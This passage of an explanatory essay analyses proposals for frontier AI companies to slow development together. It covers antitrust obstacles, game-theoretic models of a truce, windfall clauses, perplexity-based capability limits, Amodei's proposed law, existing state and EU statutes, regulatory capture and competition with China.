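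In 2023 Altman rejected a public call for a pause. In September 2026 he told employees that OpenAI might adjust its pace, possibly together with other laboratories, according to Exame's *Sam Altman diz a funcionários que a OpenAI está aberta a desacelerar* (2026). On 12 September Amodei proposed three steps: evaluators inside every frontier company, coordination between companies and democratic governments, and then coordination with China. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Such statements raise t only a little, because they are easy to make and bind nobody.

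On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that breaks it risks only its reputation. An auditor's findings could still help rivals judge whether a company is being careful.

### Whether companies may agree to go slower

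American competition law may forbid the agreement that would make both companies better off. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some kinds outright, such as price fixing and agreements solely to limit output. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from the American law firm Holland & Knight, a court could treat a promise to slow development as a limit on output, and a safety motive would then be unlikely to justify it. The firm considers it much less legally risky for companies to invest jointly in safety research while each sets its own timetable. But each company could still speed up, so this arrangement does not solve the problem in the table.

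According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, reads the law more generously. He argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output and promotes competition. He thinks it is protected by the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which allows a restriction that serves a legitimate joint project. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge tells Clubic that the companies created their own trouble by talking about slowing down. He says they could have written common safety protocols and let slower releases follow from them.

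Companies can also break antitrust law by agreeing to be less careful. According to Clubic, the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they had worked together on cleaning exhaust gases and then agreed not to do better than the law required. Roger Alford, a former antitrust official, thinks AI companies that agreed to leave out safety measures could face a similar charge.

Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI's parent and Google on 18 September. They claim that the companies made an illegal agreement when their leaders endorsed Amodei's essay, and that slower progress makes subscriptions less valuable. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs object to companies slowing down together, but not to a company slowing down by itself. To win, they will have to show that public replies to an essay amounted to an agreement, which looks difficult.

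Amodei had asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". In October, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver just to discuss safety and said OpenAI had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

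Companies could get three kinds of protection from antitrust law. Congress could exempt certain agreements, or it could create a safe harbour, which protects companies that meet stated conditions. The antitrust agencies can issue guidance without Congress, but guidance only describes how they intend to use their own powers. Private plaintiffs could still sue, and those who win can collect three times their losses.

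The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2024 and asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026, according to Winston & Strawn's *FTC And DOJ Request Public Comments* (2026). A 2014 statement still helps companies that want to share technical information about cyberattacks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* finds that the statement may also cover reports of model flaws and incidents, but does not settle whether companies may coordinate their pace or release dates. Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust division, has offered to meet any frontier laboratory that has a concrete concern.

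### Cheating, and companies that never signed

Even with the first set of payoffs, where racing alone brings 7, a truce can last if the companies face the same choice every quarter. Suppose each holds back until it discovers that the other has raced, and then races for good. Let d be the weight a company gives to the next quarter compared with this one, and suppose its rival needs k quarters to discover a breach. A cheat gets 7 for k quarters and 3 in every quarter after that, while an honest company always gets 6. Honesty pays if

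dᵏ ≥ 1/4

If rivals notice a breach within one quarter, keeping the truce is in the interest of any company with d of at least 0.25. If they need a year, d has to be at least 0.71. A company that expects to automate its research within months may care little about later quarters, because it hopes rivals will be unable to catch up by then. The truce is therefore weakest when companies are close to automating their research, which is also when it matters most, unless someone can spot a breach almost immediately.

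Embedded evaluators could check whether companies are keeping to a slowdown. An evaluator with an employee's access can see which training runs have begun and which models the researchers use. Outsiders have much cruder methods. They can usually find a large data centre, but they cannot tell from its electricity use whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers. As algorithms improve, companies can also train a better model on the same chips.

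Makers of open-weight models, who are roughly four months behind the leaders, may never join. If the members of a pact moved at a fraction v of full speed and everyone else carried on as before, outsiders with a lag of L months would catch up in

L/(1 − v) months

If the members of an agreement worked at half speed, they would lose a four-month lead in eight months. It may take longer, because followers learn from the leaders' methods and their models' answers, and would have less to copy if the leaders slowed down.

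Google, Amazon and Microsoft could put pressure on companies outside an agreement by refusing to rent them computing power. That would closely resemble the exclusion competition authorities worry about. aicentral argues in *The “Safety” Cartel* that even a shared safety test can keep a rival out, because a company that helps set the threshold influences when its competitors' models may pass.

### Sharing the prize

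Companies can also make winning the race less valuable by adopting a windfall clause, a promise to give away part of any enormous profits they make. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the idea in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). The promise would apply only to profits that reach a substantial share of the world's economic output, so making it costs companies little today.

In the first payoff table, suppose a company that races alone must give 1.5 of its 7 to the public and attaches no value to the gift. It keeps 5.5, which is less than the 6 it gets from mutual restraint, so restraint can now last. Each company must still trust the other a great deal, with t at least 80 percent. If the 1.5 went to the rival that held back, the threshold would fall to 50 percent, because a company left behind would have 2.5 instead of 1. But profit sharing between competitors raises antitrust problems of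 its own.

The promise also has to bind the company after it succeeds. A company whose profits were a noticeable share of the world economy would have the best lawyers available and might have more power than the court that had to enforce the promise. It could also spend the money on more computing and so report little profit.

OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that if another careful project that shared its values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing and help that project. It suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years. OpenAI would have to judge for itself whether a rival was careful enough, and companies seldom believe that their rivals are.

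### A shared measure of capability

Before companies can agree on a limit, they need a way to measure how far each has gone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one in November 2026 in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, and its logarithm is the average loss per token, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token. If the logarithm is natural, a log-perplexity of 0.99 means that this probability is about 37 percent on average (a geometric mean).

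| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began solving open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further major abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

Pachocki wants developers to commit to a first limit that they will not cross until they can better understand and monitor their models, for instance by finding a method to replace reading a model's written reasoning. He published OpenAI's figures even though competitors can see from them where the company stands.

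He also lists the measure's weaknesses. Companies use different test data, and OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, which means others cannot reproduce them. Some text is unpredictable, so loss has an unknown floor. If the floor were 0.6, a fall from 0.8 to 0.7 would remove half of the avoidable error. If it were 0.2, the same fall would remove only a sixth.

The most serious problem is that perplexity misses improvements made after pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 on this measure, though it came out almost three years later and could do much more. A limit based on perplexity alone would hardly have registered that progress, and companies held to it would have a strong incentive to put their effort into later training. Pachocki recommends using other measurements alongside perplexity.

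Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. These limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve, but a company would have to prove that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They want competition to continue within these limits. They write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

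Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that Altman and Brockman do not say in their statement where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. They rely on agreed standards and give governments no particular role. In terms of the payoff table, their plan could raise trust, but it would not make racing less profitable.

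### What a common rule changes

In his second essay on pacing, published the same day, Amodei asked for a law. Companies may campaign together for such a law even if they are not allowed to agree privately to slow down, because American courts generally protect joint petitions to the government.

A penalty changes the payoffs. Suppose a company that races has probability c of being caught and fined F. With the first table's numbers, racing alone now brings 7 − cF, and racing against a racing rival brings 3 − cF. If the expected fine cF is more than 2, each company does better by holding back whatever its rival does, so neither has to guess the other's plans. With a fine of 8, the authorities would need to catch more than a quarter of the companies that race.

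Amodei's proposal has five parts, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, and applies only to frontier companies.

| Part of the proposal | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | A review whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as at release, and reports of serious incidents |
| Testing and audits | Mandatory tests by agencies or licensed outsiders, with power to block training, internal use or release |
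| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with access like an employee's, much as bank supervisors have |
| Speed limit | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help to build the next one, except for safety work |
| Pacing | No training or release beyond certain levels of ability without matching progress in safety |

The waiting period limits the feedback loop in which each model speeds up work on its successor. If a new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, a wait of 60 to 90 days sets a company back 20 to 30 days. If it makes research four times as fast, the same wait sets the company back 45 to 68 days. The rule therefore has the largest effect when AI is speeding up research the most, which is why Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

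Companies could try to avoid a limit on "much more capable" models by improving a model in many small steps, none of which counts as "much more capable" by itself. An agency would have to add up the steps. It would also have to decide whether work on, say, a better way to train obedient models was safety research or capability research, since such work is often both.

thezvi supports the proposal but doubts that risk reports and tests would restrain a reluctant company. The major laboratories already test their models, and it is hard to write a reporting rule that a company can't satisfy with a good-looking document. The power to block a model is Amodei's answer, though his essay gives no figures for the thresholds that would trigger it.

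He also wants a federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states can go further. The states have acted first, and some in Washington want a federal law that overrides theirs.

### Duties already enacted

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws on frontier models. None of them sets a speed limit.

| Law | Main duties | Applies from | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
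| EU AI Act, rules for the most powerful general-purpose models | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | 3 percent of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models, normally report critical incidents within 15 days | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
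| New York's RAISE Act | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Since August 2025, Illinois has banned companies from offering AI therapy without a licensed professional, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. The ban stops companies from competing for vulnerable users in this way, however fast they develop their models.

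The American penalties are tiny by the industry's standards. Anthropic took in $1 million roughly every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A company that expected to lose $1.6 billion in sales by delaying a model for six weeks would not delay it to avoid such a fine. A fine of three percent of sales could change that decision, because a company selling $68 billion a year could owe about $2 billion.

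California's law also lets each company write the framework it must follow. A company may weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic's conditional promises therefore remain legal, but a company that fails to follow its published framework now breaks the law. The law may contribute most by increasing trust, because companies can learn of dangerous incidents that their rivals would once have kept quiet.

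### Whether the rules protect the leaders

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, says companies that request both regulation and an antitrust exemption are asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency". David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, calls Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly and their request a pretext for a cartel. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, argues that a few commercially aligned firms should not write the rules.

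Critics who say regulation favours the biggest companies have a good case. If complying with a law costs $50 million a year, that is less than a tenth of one percent of Anthropic's sales but half the sales of a start-up that takes in $100 million. A leading company may also welcome a rule that slows all its challengers. In June Scientific American noted that Anthropic had called for the option of a pause days after filing confidentially to sell shares, and that sceptics can read such announcements as business strategy.

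One reply is to exempt small companies, as Amodei proposes. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) also recommends aiming the law at large developers, because rules tied to particular models quickly go out of date. (Ball has since joined OpenAI.) Slowing only the leaders would let their challengers keep catching up. But a start-up would face the full cost of complying just as it became a serious rival.

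Ferguson's objection is strongest against a private agreement that the government exempts from competition law. If a public agency set the pace, companies would need no exemption, because they would be obeying the law. Amodei's plan also includes measures that a cartel would be unlikely to seek, such as stricter state laws and full liability for harm. Even if his motives are mixed, the danger could still be real. More than a thousand employees of these companies asked for a way to slow down, and many of them would lose money if their company's shares fell.

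### Concentrated power

Some people worry more about the power the winners would hold than about the race itself. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, has argued that governments should treat the dominance of a few companies as a danger of AI in its own right. If two or three companies controlled the only advanced systems, customers could not leave, governments would depend on them, and one company's mistake would affect everyone. Altman shares part of this worry, and in The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* he warns of "extremely dystopian" results if one person or company used a very powerful AI to impose its views on everyone else.

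This is a serious argument against mergers as a way to reduce competitive pressure, but a weaker one against a common limit on how fast companies develop AI, which would leave them all in business. An unrestrained race could also end with one winner, particularly if AI systems began to speed up AI research.

A speed limit on AI development concentrates power in the regulator. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video company Argil, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't discuss aligning the officials who could shut it down, Freedom Bunker reports. A government could block a company's model because it disliked the company. In February 2026 the US Defense Department announced that it would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to drop its limits on the use of its AI for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Published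 criteria, independent testers and appeals to a court would reduce this danger but would also slow the regulator in an emergency.

### The argument about China

The most common political objection to a slowdown is that Chinese companies will carry on. Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. If Chinese companies do carry on, American caution could give the lead to companies that answer to an authoritarian state, and the world would lose freedom without gaining safety.

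Amodei takes this seriously enough to oppose a full pause. He puts the American lead at 6 to 12 months at most. If American companies produced three major models a year and lost 20 to 30 days of progress to each waiting period, they would lose two to three months a year. The lead would then last two to six years if Chinese companies kept their present pace. Waiting periods would leave time to see whether China responds, while a complete stop would use up the lead within a year.

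Waiting would shrink the lead faster as AI takes over more of the research. At four times the normal research speed, the same waiting periods would use up about four and a half to seven months of the lead each year. If the shortest estimate of the lead is right, it would be gone in less than a year.

Amodei would therefore combine the speed limit with controls on chip exports and on China's remote access to data centres. Better security also helps, since a lead is worth little if a rival can steal the model. thezvi believes the American lead is more secure than Amodei suggests, and that the United States has enough ways to restrain China that it can take reasonable precautions.

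Those same measures make it harder to get China to agree. China Daily, a state newspaper, called the proposed arrangement a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports. To Beijing, a plan that asks China to cooperate while cutting off its supply of chips can look like an attempt to keep China behind. The two governments have agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but this doesn't require either of them to slow down.
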